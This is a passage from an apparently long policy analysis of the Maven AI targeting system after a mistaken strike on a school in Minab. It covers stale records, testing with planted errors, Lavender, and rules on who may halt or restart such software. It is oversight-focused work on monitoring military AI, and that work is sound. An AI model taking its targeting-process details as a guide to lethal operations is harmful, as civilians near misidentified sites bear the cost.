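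The most useful comparison would cover the other targets, because a single case like Minab can rarely show whether the cause was bad data or misplaced trust. Investigators could find every outdated entry among the thousand or so first-day candidates and count how many the reviewers caught. If reviewers caught most of the outdated entries they handled outside Maven but few of those they handled in it, the charge of overreliance would be strong. If they caught almost none either way, the fault would lie mainly with the database and the checks, and the March account would be more credible.

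For now, the outdated record is well supported, because several news organisations with different sources report it and satellite images are consistent with their reports. Overreliance on Maven is plausible, but the evidence comes from unnamed officials describing a document that nobody outside the government can read. Those officials are better placed to know than Semafor's sources were, though they may also prefer an explanation that spreads the blame. The haste is better documented than its effect. Reviewers who were confident in the site's classification might have spent extra time on other targets, so more time would have helped mainly if somebody had required a fresh check of every site, including those nobody doubted.

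### What changed at Central Command

The Pentagon has published no account of its repairs. Yeshiva World News, relaying Bloomberg, reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir together made the dozens of changes to Maven. Besides flagging inconsistencies, the software can now help analysts judge whether a building's use is military or civilian. The added open-source material covers civilian activity near a target, and the tighter reviews include refreshing planned targets before a strike. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the new checks had already caught some anomalies. Outsiders can't judge how well the checks work without knowing how many anomalies they caught, how many they missed and how many alerts were false alarms.

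The open-source material would have helped at Minab, because the school posted photographs of its pupils. It would help less with the shed, because a furniture maker with six employees and no website leaves few traces online. The software may find no inconsistency only because it found no information, and an officer who reads "no inconsistencies found" as "checked and clear" will become more confident without being better informed. Central Command's staff reportedly trusted Maven to find stale records when it had no such function. Now that it has one, they have more reason to trust it, and people may find it even harder to catch the errors it misses.

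The changes also leave the source of the error in place, because Maven cannot correct the authoritative databases. Even if Central Command sees a warning in Maven, a planner elsewhere who takes the same record straight from MIDB would still get the uncorrected entry. Some experts want entries compared automatically with public services such as Google Maps, so that mismatches could be sent to an analyst. That would find many schools and clinics with little effort, but somebody would still have to update the entry, the step that failed at Minab.

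The Decoder quotes a less technical explanation from Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven. He called targeting a moribund career field that had declined during two decades of counterterrorism, and recalled that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for the work. If he is right, more software will not make up for the shortage of people who know what to use it for.

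### Repairing the system while using it

No one has reported that Maven or any of its functions was suspended after the strike. The user numbers Harper reported in September show that its use continued on a large scale. The stricter refresh procedures may be a restriction, since they add a check before an attack. That depends on whether they are compulsory and when they began, and neither is public.

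Timing matters because American forces struck roughly 12,000 of the campaign's 13,000 targets after the first day, when some Pentagon personnel already knew what had happened at Minab. A repair in May would have come too late to protect anyone in that campaign.

There is a good case for keeping Maven running during repairs. Switching it off would have taken the shared map away from commanders while Iran was firing back, and would not have corrected the school's record or any other. The people making the changes also needed Maven's users to report whether new warnings were useful, because it would have been hard to reproduce a targeting staff under that much pressure in a laboratory.

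The main argument for halting first is that one entry had stayed wrong for years despite several reviews, a note and possibly an alert, and nobody could have known that weekend how many others were like it. Changing software in the middle of a campaign also risks new faults and can destroy the evidence of the old one. The public record, including Shabibi's work on Somalia, does not support the fear that civilians would have been less safe without Maven, although attacks in Somalia were far less frequent.

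Much of this disagreement goes away if the halt covers only strikes on fixed sites with old records, and only until analysts have checked those sites again. If half of the 12,000 later targets were such sites (an invented share), checking all 6,000 at 20 minutes each would take 2,000 analyst-hours. That is about 54 analyst-hours a day, which two or three analysts on duty around the clock could manage if recent images were available. Even if only one record in 500 was wrong, the checks would spare 12 places. Central Command could have ordered them on the evening of 28 February, kept using Maven's map and missile-launch warnings, and let Palantir's engineers work on a copy of the software while investigators kept the original.

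Central Command may have done some of this. If it did, it has reason to say so, because an immediate freeze on unchecked sites would be the best evidence that it took the error seriously.

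## Testing the system before it is used again

After the error at the shed, engineers might add a warning to every record that nobody has reviewed for five years. For the bus garage, they might retrain the vision model on pictures of buses in snow. Either repair could fail or fix only the case that prompted it. To learn how well any repair works, including Central Command's new checks in Maven, someone has to test it on cases where the right answer is known.

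### From the old error to new cases

Testers first try to reproduce the error in the old software. They load the version and the 2015 entry that investigators saved, check whether the software flags the shed as a target, and then change one thing at a time. If the shed is no longer flagged once they correct the entry, the record caused the error. If it is still flagged, the vision model or something else contributed. Testers who can't reproduce the error can't tell whether the repair fixed it.

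Testers need to run each prompt through a language model many times, because its answers vary. If it invents a justification for a strike in one answer out of 20 on average, testers who run the prompt 20 times have a 36% chance of never seeing the fault. They need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Next, testers replay past cases through the repaired software, including cases the old version got right, since a repair can break something else. They should also count false alarms. In the invented queue of 1,000 targets, 400 had old records, and about 27 of those were wrong. The five-year warning would flag all 400, so staff would see about 14 false alarms for each real error. According to CNN's sources, commanders in a hurry already set such alerts aside.

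Engineers know the old cases and may have tuned the repair to them, so testers need cases the engineers have never seen. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI, requires such a test set. The set must share no examples with the training data, stay hidden from the developers and include unfamiliar conditions.

After a misidentification, that set should contain many civilian places that look military, such as bus garages, schools in former barracks and clinics that share a wall with a base. The manual does not call for them, and its examples of unnecessary harm are harm to users, equipment and other systems. A bill from Senator Adam Schiff would require tests with a realistic civilian presence, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), but it concerns autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and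 might not cover Maven.

### How many cases are enough

If software makes errors at a rate *p*, the chance that it gets all *n* independent cases right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, the chance of 300 correct cases in a row is 4.9%. Testers who see 300 cases without an error can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. They can approximate this upper limit by dividing three by the number of error-free cases.

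| Independent cases, all correct | Error rate still plausible | Wrong targets at that rate among 13,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | About 1,240 |
| 300 | 1% | 130 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 13 |

The last column uses the number of targets that American forces reportedly struck in the war against Iran. These limits are slightly tighter than the ranges given earlier for the old records because they cover only how high the error rate might be, not how low.

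Even if a system makes no errors in 300 test cases, its true error rate could still be about 1%, which would mean 130 wrong targets in a campaign of that size. One error among the 300 raises the highest plausible error rate to about 1.6%, and testers would then need roughly 470 cases in total, with no second error, to bring it back below 1%.

At 20 minutes per site, analysts need 1,000 hours to establish the correct answers for a test set of 3,000 sites. That takes more than ten days with four analysts on duty at all times. A force that prepares the test set in peacetime can run the test in an afternoon during a war.

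A pass is weaker evidence when a supplier has made repeated attempts. A version with a 1% error rate has about a one-in-20 chance of passing a 300-case test by luck. If a supplier submits 14 such versions, each for a fresh test, the chance that at least one passes is about even. At the Pentagon's 30-day pace for new models, a supplier could make 14 attempts in little more than a year. Testers should record the failures as well as the pass.

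### What a good score can hide

The arithmetic assumes independent cases. Suppose the 300 cases are 30 pictures each of ten buildings, and the model always gets a given building either right or wrong. Then the testers have only ten independent cases, and ten cases without an error are compatible with an error rate of 26%. The same problem arises if all the pictures come from one town, or if all the records come from one careful analyst.

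The test cases must also resemble the conditions in which the force will use the software. The experimental Air Force model that was "confidently wrong" in 2021 is the standard warning. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, it did well on data from a sensor looking for a single missile at a slanting angle. When the Air Force gave it data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, its accuracy was 25% and its reported confidence was 90%.

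Testers could not have predicted that drop in accuracy from thousands of error-free cases at the first angle. The result is five years old and is weak evidence of how accurate today's models are. But testers still have to test the system separately for each new sensor, season and region, and compare the model's stated confidence with how often it is right.

High overall scores can hide errors on rare types of civilian sites. Suppose the software is tested on 3,000 buildings: 1,500 military buildings, 1,470 ordinary civilian buildings and 30 schools. Its only mistake is to label 15 of the schools as military. It has mislabeled half the schools, but its overall accuracy is 99.5%. The manual also requires two other measures, precision (the share of "military" labels that are right) and recall (the share of real military sites found), which are 99% and 100% in this example.

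The remedy is to score schools separately and to include enough of them. Showing an error rate below 1% for schools takes about 300 schools, however many depots and barracks the test contains. Public maps make ordinary schools easy to find, but the schools that matter most after Minab, those beside a base or in former military buildings, are much harder to find in that number.

Maven's published accuracy figures do not help a commander decide whether to use the system again. Military Times presented 60% as Maven's overall accuracy, but Just Security describes it as the score for tanks in early tests. A commander can infer almost nothing from that score about how well the model identifies schools.

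Someone must also decide what score is good enough. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would require that AI systems used for force make no more errors than trained human operators. The human analysts in the Maven comparison were right 84% of the time, so software could match them and still be wrong in 16 cases out of 100. Comparing people and software on the same cases is useful for deciding whether to switch back to manual work, but it doesn't make either error rate acceptable.

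### Planting errors for the reviewers

A bad target proposed by the software does less damage if reviewers reject it, so testers need to test the reviewers too. The manual requires testers to assess whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. They can do this by planting known errors among the real target nominations, much as airports insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage to see whether screeners notice.

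Suppose testers plant 40 civilian buildings and the reviewers catch 34, or 85%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 94%. If 2% of 13,000 nominations are wrong, reviewers would let through 39 wrong targets at a catch rate of 85%, and 78 at a rate of 70%.

Some of the planted errors should be stale records without a warning, because Central Command's staff reportedly expected Maven to warn them when a record was stale. Others should carry a high confidence score, to measure automation bias directly. Testers also have to count how many genuine targets the reviewers reject, since a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error.

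Testers can plant known errors, such as a school marked as a military target, in the folders that reviewers check. In a training exercise a missed error can't kill anyone, but reviewers who know they are in a test will look harder. Reviewers behave more naturally on the live system, but a planted school could end up on a strike list, so testers would need a technical block that keeps planted targets from leaving the review stage, and they would have to test the block first. People also tend to overlook things that rarely appear, so reviewers will probably catch a larger share of errors in a test with one in every 20 folders than in a real queue with one in 200.

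### Running without acting, then returning in stages

A system can pass all these tests and still fail in use, because live data arrive late, sensors break and users work under pressure. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, cautions that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance. So before anyone acts on the repaired software's output, a force can run it alongside a human team. Both propose targets from the same day's information, but only the human team's proposals are passed on.

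A third group then checks the disagreements against fresh evidence. It must also sample the agreements, because the team and the software may both have trusted the same 2015 entry. If they disagree on 60 of 1,000 sites, for example, the third group checks all 60 and then 100 of the remaining 940. Even if all 100 are right, up to about 28 of the 940 could be wrong. Parallel running requires a second set of analysts throughout, which a small targeting cell may not have in wartime.

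The force can then return the software to use in stages. The limits in this example are invented.

| Stage | What the software may nominate | Who checks | What triggers a new halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed sites far from towns | A second analyst checks every nomination against fresh images | Two wrong nominations in the first 100 |
| 2 | Fixed sites anywhere | A second analyst checks every site in or near a town and one in five elsewhere | Two wrong in any 100 checked, or one school or clinic that passes review |
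| 3 | Everything it nominated before | A second analyst checks a daily random sample and every site near a school or clinic | The stage 2 limits, or a new model, sensor or region |

Any such limit will sometimes halt good software and sometimes miss bad software. The stage 1 limit would halt software with a 5% error rate in 96% of trials and software with a 1% error rate in 26%. Halting at the third error instead of the second would cut unnecessary halts of the better software to 8%, but it would miss the worse software in 12% of trials. The lower limit seems better because stage 1 covers only some targets and a halt does little harm.

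The staff should write the limits down before the first stage begins. A commander who sets them afterwards, with a long target list waiting, can find a reason to discount an error. The Department of Defense manual supports parts of this approach. It requires testers to support monitoring of systems in use, such as automatic alerts and the ability to go back to an earlier version. The programme manager must also set criteria that trigger new tests. The manual gives no figures for the monitoring or the criteria.

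### Lavender and the 90% sample

The Israeli army reportedly authorised sweeping use of Lavender, software that rated Gaza's residents, after a single test. The account comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call that relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that about two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected, and found it about 90% accurate in identifying links to Hamas.

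After that, according to the officers, nobody had to examine why the software had picked a person or look at the raw intelligence. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant, to confirm that the target was a man. That check would miss any civilian man a tester planted on the list.

A sample of several hundred people is large enough to give a useful estimate of the error rate. If 30 of 300 people sampled were wrongly marked, the 95% range for that rate would be about 7% to 14%. The officers said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak. At a 10% error rate, 3,700 of them would be wrongly marked, with a range of about 2,500 to 5,200. The number of deaths would differ, because the army did not attack everyone on the list and because the attacks on family homes that the officers described could also kill other people.

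The sample doesn't support even these numbers if the list changed after the check, as the officers say it did. One said that they lowered the rating threshold for attacks on days when they didn't have enough targets, and that the list grew or shrank depending on the threshold. Each new threshold needs a new sample, because lowering it may add names that are wrong more often. As a hypothetical example, if the original threshold produced 20,000 names with 10% wrong, and a lower one added 17,000 with 25% wrong, the full list would have 6,250 wrong names, or 17%.

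It is also unclear what counted as a correct identification. One source said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. If the people who checked the sample used an equally broad definition, they would have counted some civilians as correctly identified militants. The sources also described mistakes that could arise after any sample was checked, such as when a militant handed his phone to a son or brother.

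One intelligence officer defended the practice by saying there is no time in war to investigate every junior militant. Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and about 12,300 hours at 20 minutes each. The longer checks would take 100 analysts about 12 days of ten-hour shifts. That is a heavy workload, but a large army could manage it, and it could have started with the people it meant to attack first.

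The Israeli military disputes nearly all of this. In its April 2024 reply to the Guardian, the IDF described Lavender as simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It denied using AI that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. A fuller IDF statement (2024, last updated October 2026) says that a trained analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification, and a commander decides separately whether to strike. Nobody may rely on the database alone, however accurate it is. The military also says it keeps the data up to date and that such tools reduce errors.

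If that is what happened in practice, the 10% error rate matters much less. A tool that is right nine times in ten is a good way to decide whom analysts should investigate, and the 3,700 wrong names would be leads for them to reject.

Outside evidence partly supports each side. Human Rights Watch (2024) cites a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". The organisation believes this tool is Lavender or uses the same technology. The description is hard to reconcile with the military's denial that it uses AI to make such predictions. But Abraham reports that the officer also emphasised in the presentation that people make the final decisions, which fits the military's account. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the army used these tools, and RUSI's *The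 Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that nobody can fully judge the reported claims without access to the systems.

In its statements, the military describes what its rules require, while the officers describe what they did, so both accounts could be accurate if units ignored the rules. The accounts conflict directly on whether the army authorised officers to skip the independent check. The military's statements do not address the reported sample or give an error rate. The written approval, if one exists, and the sample's results would settle much of the dispute.

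### Who sets the tests and who runs them

No public American rule seems to prescribe tests for targeting software that has misidentified a target. The 2024 manual comes closest because it covers testing throughout a system's life, but it sets no maximum error rate. It also excludes generative AI until test procedures mature, so it probably covers Maven's vision models but not the language models connected to them. In a June 2026 court filing quoted by Just Security, the Pentagon's chief AI officer swore that one such model, a version of xAI's chatbot Grok, had contributed to Maven workflows behind strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

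Other American requirements are weaker or take effect later. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) offers guidance for testing during development. Congress has also ordered a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). The framework is due in June 2027, and the department must assess its major systems, defined as those with at least 500 users a year, by January 2028. Maven easily qualifies as a major system, but the assessment deadline falls 22 months after the Minab strike, and Congress set no performance thresholds.

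In Britain, JSP 936's requirement of a review "at the appropriate level" fixes neither a number of test cases nor an acceptable error rate.

Under the American manual, each service designates a test organisation to run operational tests. The Army's organisation would presumably test Maven, since the Army now manages all Maven contracts, according to Bloomberg (2026). The March 2026 memo that made Maven a formal programme included a promise of rigorous testing standards, but no test results appear to be public.

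A separate Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, reviews the test plans of programmes on its oversight list. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 106 of the office's 126 authorised civilian posts were filled when Hegseth cut the number to 30 in May 2025. The number had risen to 45 by September 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The May reorganisation also eliminated the office's directorate for emerging technologies.

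GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) says the oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173 in a year, though some left because they had finished testing or the Pentagon had cancelled them. Only 15 of about 110 programmes on one fast-track route were on the list in February 2026. Staff told the auditors that they now handled more programmes, some outside their expertise, and that undocumented faults were more likely to reach troops. The auditors identified no case of this.

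Hegseth has defended faster weapons buying in general: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The argument has some force when troops lack a missile defence, because waiting leaves them exposed. It is much weaker for software that has just helped to misidentify a target, because the people most at risk from an untested repair are civilians near the next target.

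The Pentagon's AI office, which issues guidance on testing AI, has also lost some independence. It reported to the deputy secretary until 2025, when the department moved it under the official responsible for research and engineering. Its acting deputy head told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the change lets it move much more quickly. DefenseScoop reported that the acting deputy for acquisitions and assurance was among the staff who had left.

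Outsiders may also see less of the results. In August 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross challenged the Pentagon's decision to classify weapons test reports that it used to publish, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. In their letter, they point out that the law requires the testing director to send Congress an unclassified version at the same time as a classified one (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). For a targeting system, the unclassified version could state how many schools the test included and how many the software got wrong, without revealing any targets.

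## Who may approve resumption

After software passes a test, someone still has to judge that the results are good enough, accept the remaining risk and order the software back into use. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a rule specifying who does this after a misidentification. Britain's directive and the Red Cross's recommendations both call for a review before use resumes, but neither specifies who approves resumption.

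If nobody is responsible for approving resumption, a system can return to full use by accident. Hawley thinks this happened with the Patriot batteries in 2003, when an officer ordered their launchers to "ready". A separate written order to resume, worded unlike any routine order, would remove that risk.

### Four possible approvers

The speeds in this table are rough estimates.

| Who approves | Speed | Knowledge | Independence | Who bears the blame if the error recurs |
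|---|---|---|---|---|
| The officer who halted the system | Minutes | Knows what prompted the halt, but perhaps not whether the repair works | Low, because this officer still needs targets | That officer, even if others made the repair |
| A higher commander | Hours | Sees reports from several units, but relies on briefings | Some distance from the error, none from the campaign | The commander |
| A commander, if a technical or legal authority agrees | A day or more | Strong on test results or law, weaker on the fighting | High, if the authority is outside the chain of command | Two people, who may blame each other |
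| A senior civilian, who informs the legislature | Days or weeks | Knows least about the particular fault | Outside the command, but close to the politics of the war | An official whom legislators can question |

After a false alarm, the officer who ordered the halt is well placed to approve resumption. If the staff learn, for example, that the sofas were for the soldiers' canteen and the shed is still an army workshop, that officer knows what caused the worry and can see that it has been resolved. But after a confirmed misidentification, someone must judge whether the repair works, and an officer in one targeting cell may not know whether the same fault has appeared elsewhere.

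A higher commander can compare reports from several units, move analysts between them or accept fewer targets for a while. But that commander is also judged on the results of the same campaign. After Minab, Admiral Cooper ordered the investigation into his own command's strike. Even if an officer in that position had good reasons to approve a restart, outsiders would have little cause to trust the decision.

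Requiring an independent authority to agree to resumption deals with that problem, provided the authority has enough staff. The Pentagon's operational test office might not have enough after its staff cuts. If each review took a week, commanders would look for ways to avoid it. A one-day deadline for narrow restarts would help, as long as a missed deadline sends the case to a higher official and leaves the halt in place.

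A lawyer can advise whether the new checks satisfy the duty to verify targets, but cannot tell from a legal file how often the software is wrong, which is the tester's job to measure. The tester can sign for the evidence, the lawyer for the procedure, and the commander for the decision to accept the remaining risk, to stop them from blaming one another.

A senior civilian can consider every command that uses the software and answer to the legislature for the result. But a senior civilian is slow to decide and not necessarily stricter than a military officer. Hegseth has said he intends to accept more risk in buying weapons, so a defence secretary with his views might approve a restart that a cautious admiral would refuse.

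Who may approve resumption should probably depend on how serious the error was. After a false alarm, a duty officer at the next headquarters could lift the halt. After a confirmed misidentification, a higher commander would need a tester's agreement to lift it. If people had died or the force had suspended the whole system, a senior civilian would decide. Releasing an individual target need not require any of these approvals. In the invented queue, an analyst who finds fresh evidence that a frozen target is still a depot can release it, while the ban on nominations from old records stays in force.

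### Many who can halt, few who can resume

Stopping planned strikes on fixed sites usually delays them by only hours, whereas restarting a faulty system can kill people, so it makes sense to require more evidence for a restart than for a halt. Judging a restart also takes more expertise, because anyone looking at the screen may notice a playground, but few people can tell whether a repaired model works.

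To illustrate with invented figures, if ten people can halt Maven's target nominations and each independently has a 30% chance of noticing a given fault, the chance that at least one of them notices it is 97%. In practice it would be lower, because people looking at the same 2015 photograph tend to miss the same things.

The ten people who can halt the system will also raise false alarms. If each does so on 1% of days, the command will have a false alarm about every ten days. The system would be halted by mistake less than 2% of the time if someone could lift each mistaken halt in four hours, but about a third of the time if lifting one took five days. So the time lost by letting many people halt the system depends mainly on how fast someone can lift a mistaken halt.

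The objection to a strict restart rule is that it makes people slow to halt the software. Suppose an officer thinks that leaving a real fault in place is as bad as 100 hours of needless suspension. If a mistaken halt lasts four hours, the officer should stop the software when the chance of a real fault is above about 4%. If it lasts five days, the officer should wait until the chance is above about 55%. The longer halt would therefore lead the same officer to leave the software running despite worrying evidence of a fault.

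This objection is serious when applied to sending every halt to the Pentagon, but weaker when applied to requiring strict approval after a confirmed error. The duty officer at the next headquarters can check the alarm the same day, and the slower procedure begins only if the misidentification is confirmed. Commanders also need to protect people who halt in good faith and turn out to be wrong. Letting halts expire automatically would be a poor solution, because a busy staff could wait for the deadline to pass.

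### The autonomous-weapons directive and the AI strategy

The senior review in Directive 3000.09 (current edition 2023) is the closest thing in existing American policy to a restart approval. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the department fields them. The reviewers at the fielding stage are the Under Secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest American officer. In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review but not the legal review. The directive also requires testers to check that the software's safety features still work after a change.

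Maven does not need this senior review. Even if it is a weapons system, as General Donahue thought, it would be semi-autonomous because a person selects its targets, and the directive exempts semi-autonomous systems. If the directive did apply, it still would not provide a rule for resuming use. A substantial modification can require a new review, but a halt alone does not appear to.

The enacted defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to report waivers of the directive to Congress. This is useful for autonomous weapons, but the reports won't cover Maven, which needs no waiver because it doesn't require senior review.

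The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy favours speed. Its Barrier Removal Board could waive a resumption rule that existed only in department policy, perhaps at the request of the programme whose software had been paused or restricted. Congress could prevent this by putting the rule in a statute.

The strategy's preference for speed has some merit here. If engineers have fixed the model that mistook buses for army lorries, each week of paperwork keeps the faulty version in use wherever staff have restricted it rather than paused it. And if a new model arrives each month but approval takes six weeks, the approver will always be judging a version that the Pentagon has already replaced. These delays are a reason to keep a test set and a tester ready, not to skip the test.

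### What S. 4656 would require

On 2 June 2026, U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which would require senior approval for AI decision support. The bill would create a class of "high-consequence" applications that expressly includes AI used for "intelligence fusion or target recommendation for lethal operations", a description that fits Maven well.

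Before the Pentagon deployed such an application in operations, an official would have to determine in writing that it met the bill's requirements. The official could not rank below an Under Secretary or the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The department would have to complete realistic testing and a legal review, and document the software's intended uses and known limits. It would also need logs good enough for an investigation, continuous monitoring, training, and a fallback in case the software fails.

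The bill would also require the department to have clear procedures for trained operators to deactivate or override the software, including "the circumstances requiring such actions". The department would therefore have to specify, before a war, which events oblige an operator to switch off or override it. The bill does not list a misidentified target as one of those events, and all its requirements apply only "as appropriate to the application", which leaves the official considerable discretion.

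Each application would also need an accountable decision-maker, or a chain of them, with the "authority and practical ability" to pause it. A commander with the authority to pause target nominations could hardly do so during a missile attack if it also meant losing the map of friendly forces.

The bill has no clause on restarting software after a pause. Pentagon lawyers would probably conclude that the original written approval still stood, because it is for an application and nothing in the bill cancels it when somebody pauses the software. One could argue that a restart needs new approval. The bill defines "operational deployment" as use in support of a real mission, not as first use, so returning to use after a suspension might count as a new deployment.

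Under another part of the bill, Congress's authorisation of an otherwise banned autonomous weapon would expire after three years. To renew it, the Secretary of Defense would have to certify that the weapon had operated within its approved limits. A similar provision for targeting software could end its approval when a force confirms a misidentification and require a new written determination before the force resumes the affected use.

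Congress might not hear about a restart either, because the Secretary would have to notify the armed services committees only before the "initial" deployment of a category of application. The notice would be due 15 days before deployment. That is two-fifths of a 38-day campaign, so a wartime Pentagon would probably use the exception for extraordinary circumstances, which allows notice up to 48 hours after deployment. At the average pace of the Iran campaign, American forces would strike about 680 targets in those 48 hours. Because the notice covers a category, one notice about targeting software might also cover systems the Pentagon deployed later.

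### Is a misidentified target a "covered incident"?

S. 4656 also requires companies that supply frontier models to report "covered incidents". Frontier models are large general-purpose models that the Secretary designates as significant for national security. The definition of a covered incident mainly concerns theft, sabotage and dangerous model behaviour, and does not mention misidentified targets or harm to civilians.

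| Cause of the error | Is it a covered incident? |
|---|---|
| A stale record describes the shed as a workshop | Probably not. The listed data problems are poisoning, corruption, manipulation and unauthorised alteration, and nobody altered this entry |
| A vision model labels buses as army lorries | Possibly, as "materially concerning model behavior", if it poses a significant risk to the department's operations and the supplier had not disclosed it |
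| A screen hides a low confidence score | Probably not, because the model itself behaved normally |
| An analyst mistakes irrigation pipes for rocket tubes | No, unless the Secretary chooses to treat it as one |

The Secretary can treat any incident as covered if timely notice is necessary to protect national security or the department's operations. That could include a school struck because of an old record, but the head of the department that struck the school would decide whether to include it.

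Even the bus error might go unreported. The reporting duty applies only to companies that supply a frontier model, so the maker of a small vision model may be exempt. A company with the duty must report concerning behaviour within seven days of discovering it, but Anthropic, for one, cannot see what military users ask its model. If the Pentagon discovered the behaviour, it would have to notify the committees itself. Neither reporting requirement would oblige anyone to stop using the model.

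### The House defence bill

The House draft of the annual defence policy act comes closer to a resumption rule. *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, published by the House Armed Services Committee in May 2026, would create a programme for reporting AI incidents across the department.

This bill's definitions suit misidentification much better than those in S. 4656. It defines an incident as an event in which an AI system causes unintended harm, or could foreseeably have caused significant harm, so a cancelled strike on the shed might qualify. It also defines a "covered AI vulnerability", which includes systemic problems in a "related component" that create a safety risk. An outdated database that feeds Maven seems to fit, so the bill could still apply if officials objected that the database, not the AI, had caused the error.

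A designated official would sort each report by whether it needed a local, programme-level or department-wide response. In department-wide cases, the official would have to require a written plan of correction, and someone would have to validate that any measures in the plan were in place "before continued operational use". Of the texts before Congress, this one comes closest to making repair a condition of resumption.

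The condition is still weak. At programme level, re-testing and restrictions are only examples of what the Secretary may consider appropriate, so whether anyone has to pause can depend on which category the official chooses. The validation must show that staff have carried out the measures, but not that the measures work, so a warning that commanders click past would satisfy it. The draft also does not name the validator, so the programme office could validate its own repair.

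The programme would, however, partly address the objection about slow halts. It emphasises non-punitive reporting, and the department could not retaliate against a soldier or contractor merely for reporting in good faith.

Section 1513 of the draft would extend Pentagon policy to AI that supports or "materially influences" decisions on the use of force, explicitly including target development. Within a year, the Secretary would have to set requirements for approving, testing and periodically reviewing such systems. A rule on resumption would fit among these requirements, but the section does not require one. It does require procedures for quickly fielding software after material changes, which could let a repaired system return to use before the test evidence justified it.

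The Pentagon would not have to suspend anything while officials wrote the policy. Reports to Congress twice a year, until the end of 2032, would show whether the systems reviewed had been approved, restricted or suspended. A suspension that began and ended between two reports might not appear in either, and members could learn of a restart only from a change in a system's status. Section 1512 would write the 30-day goal for new models into law for AI platforms shared across the department.

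The section numbers later changed. Just Security lists the incident programme as section 1502 of the House bill and the policy update as section 1524. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* confirms that the bill the House passed included the incident programme.

### The Senate's rules on human responsibility

The Senate committee's version focuses more on the people using the software. According to Just Security, section 1647 would require that commanders and operators be able to supervise, intervene in and end the use of force by an autonomous weapon or targeting AI. The section sorts systems into two tiers by how much human judgment they need, and operators would learn to question, override and disengage them. Section 1653 would require regulations that keep the use of force under an accountable human chain of command.

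The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* adds that the bill would create a repository of failures and near misses. The bill would require the operational test office to ensure that covered systems work in realistic conditions, though the Pentagon's budget request that year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

These provisions would make it easier to stop a system and to find out who was responsible for using it, but neither account describes a rule about who may restart it. Just Security also finds that none of the separate Senate bills deals with reviews after a strike in which AI contributed to civilian harm. Without such a review, the person approving a restart might not know what harm the error had caused.

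Several of those bills, all from 2026, would still help an approver:

- Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the U.S. Senate's *HALO Act Text* (2026), would require accountable individuals for weapon systems that use AI to recommend or prioritise targets. It would reach Maven only if Maven counts as an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.
- Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, would require the Pentagon to keep records of targeting decisions, so an approver could see what the reviewers had seen.
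- The bill from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, would make it policy both to maximise the use of AI and to keep it under "continuous and rigorous human oversight". An approver could cite either half.

A bipartisan House bill would restrict AI targeting from the start. For five years, commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, except in missile defence, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The requirement is a good idea, but its wording may not be enough. A database entry that an analyst typed in 2015 is a non-AI source, and it would confirm that the shed is a workshop. The source also needs to be recent and independent of whatever the software used.

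### What was law in December 2026

None of the 2027 provisions appears to have become law by early December 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) records that the House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. On 14 July, a Senate vote to move towards debating its own version had failed with 50 in favour and 46 against, short of the 60 it needed. Senate Democrats objected to the war with Iran and the size of the budget, not to the AI provisions.

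After the November elections, the House and Senate still had to agree on the bill's text. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain on 17 November. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the bill together with defence spending. If the bill has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and its supporters will have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control.

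| Text | Status in early December 2026 | What it offers on resumption |
|---|---|---|
| Defence act for fiscal 2026 | Law | Reports of waivers of Directive 3000.09, and an assessment of major AI systems by January 2028 |
| Directive 3000.09 | Department policy | Senior review of some autonomous weapons, but not of Maven |
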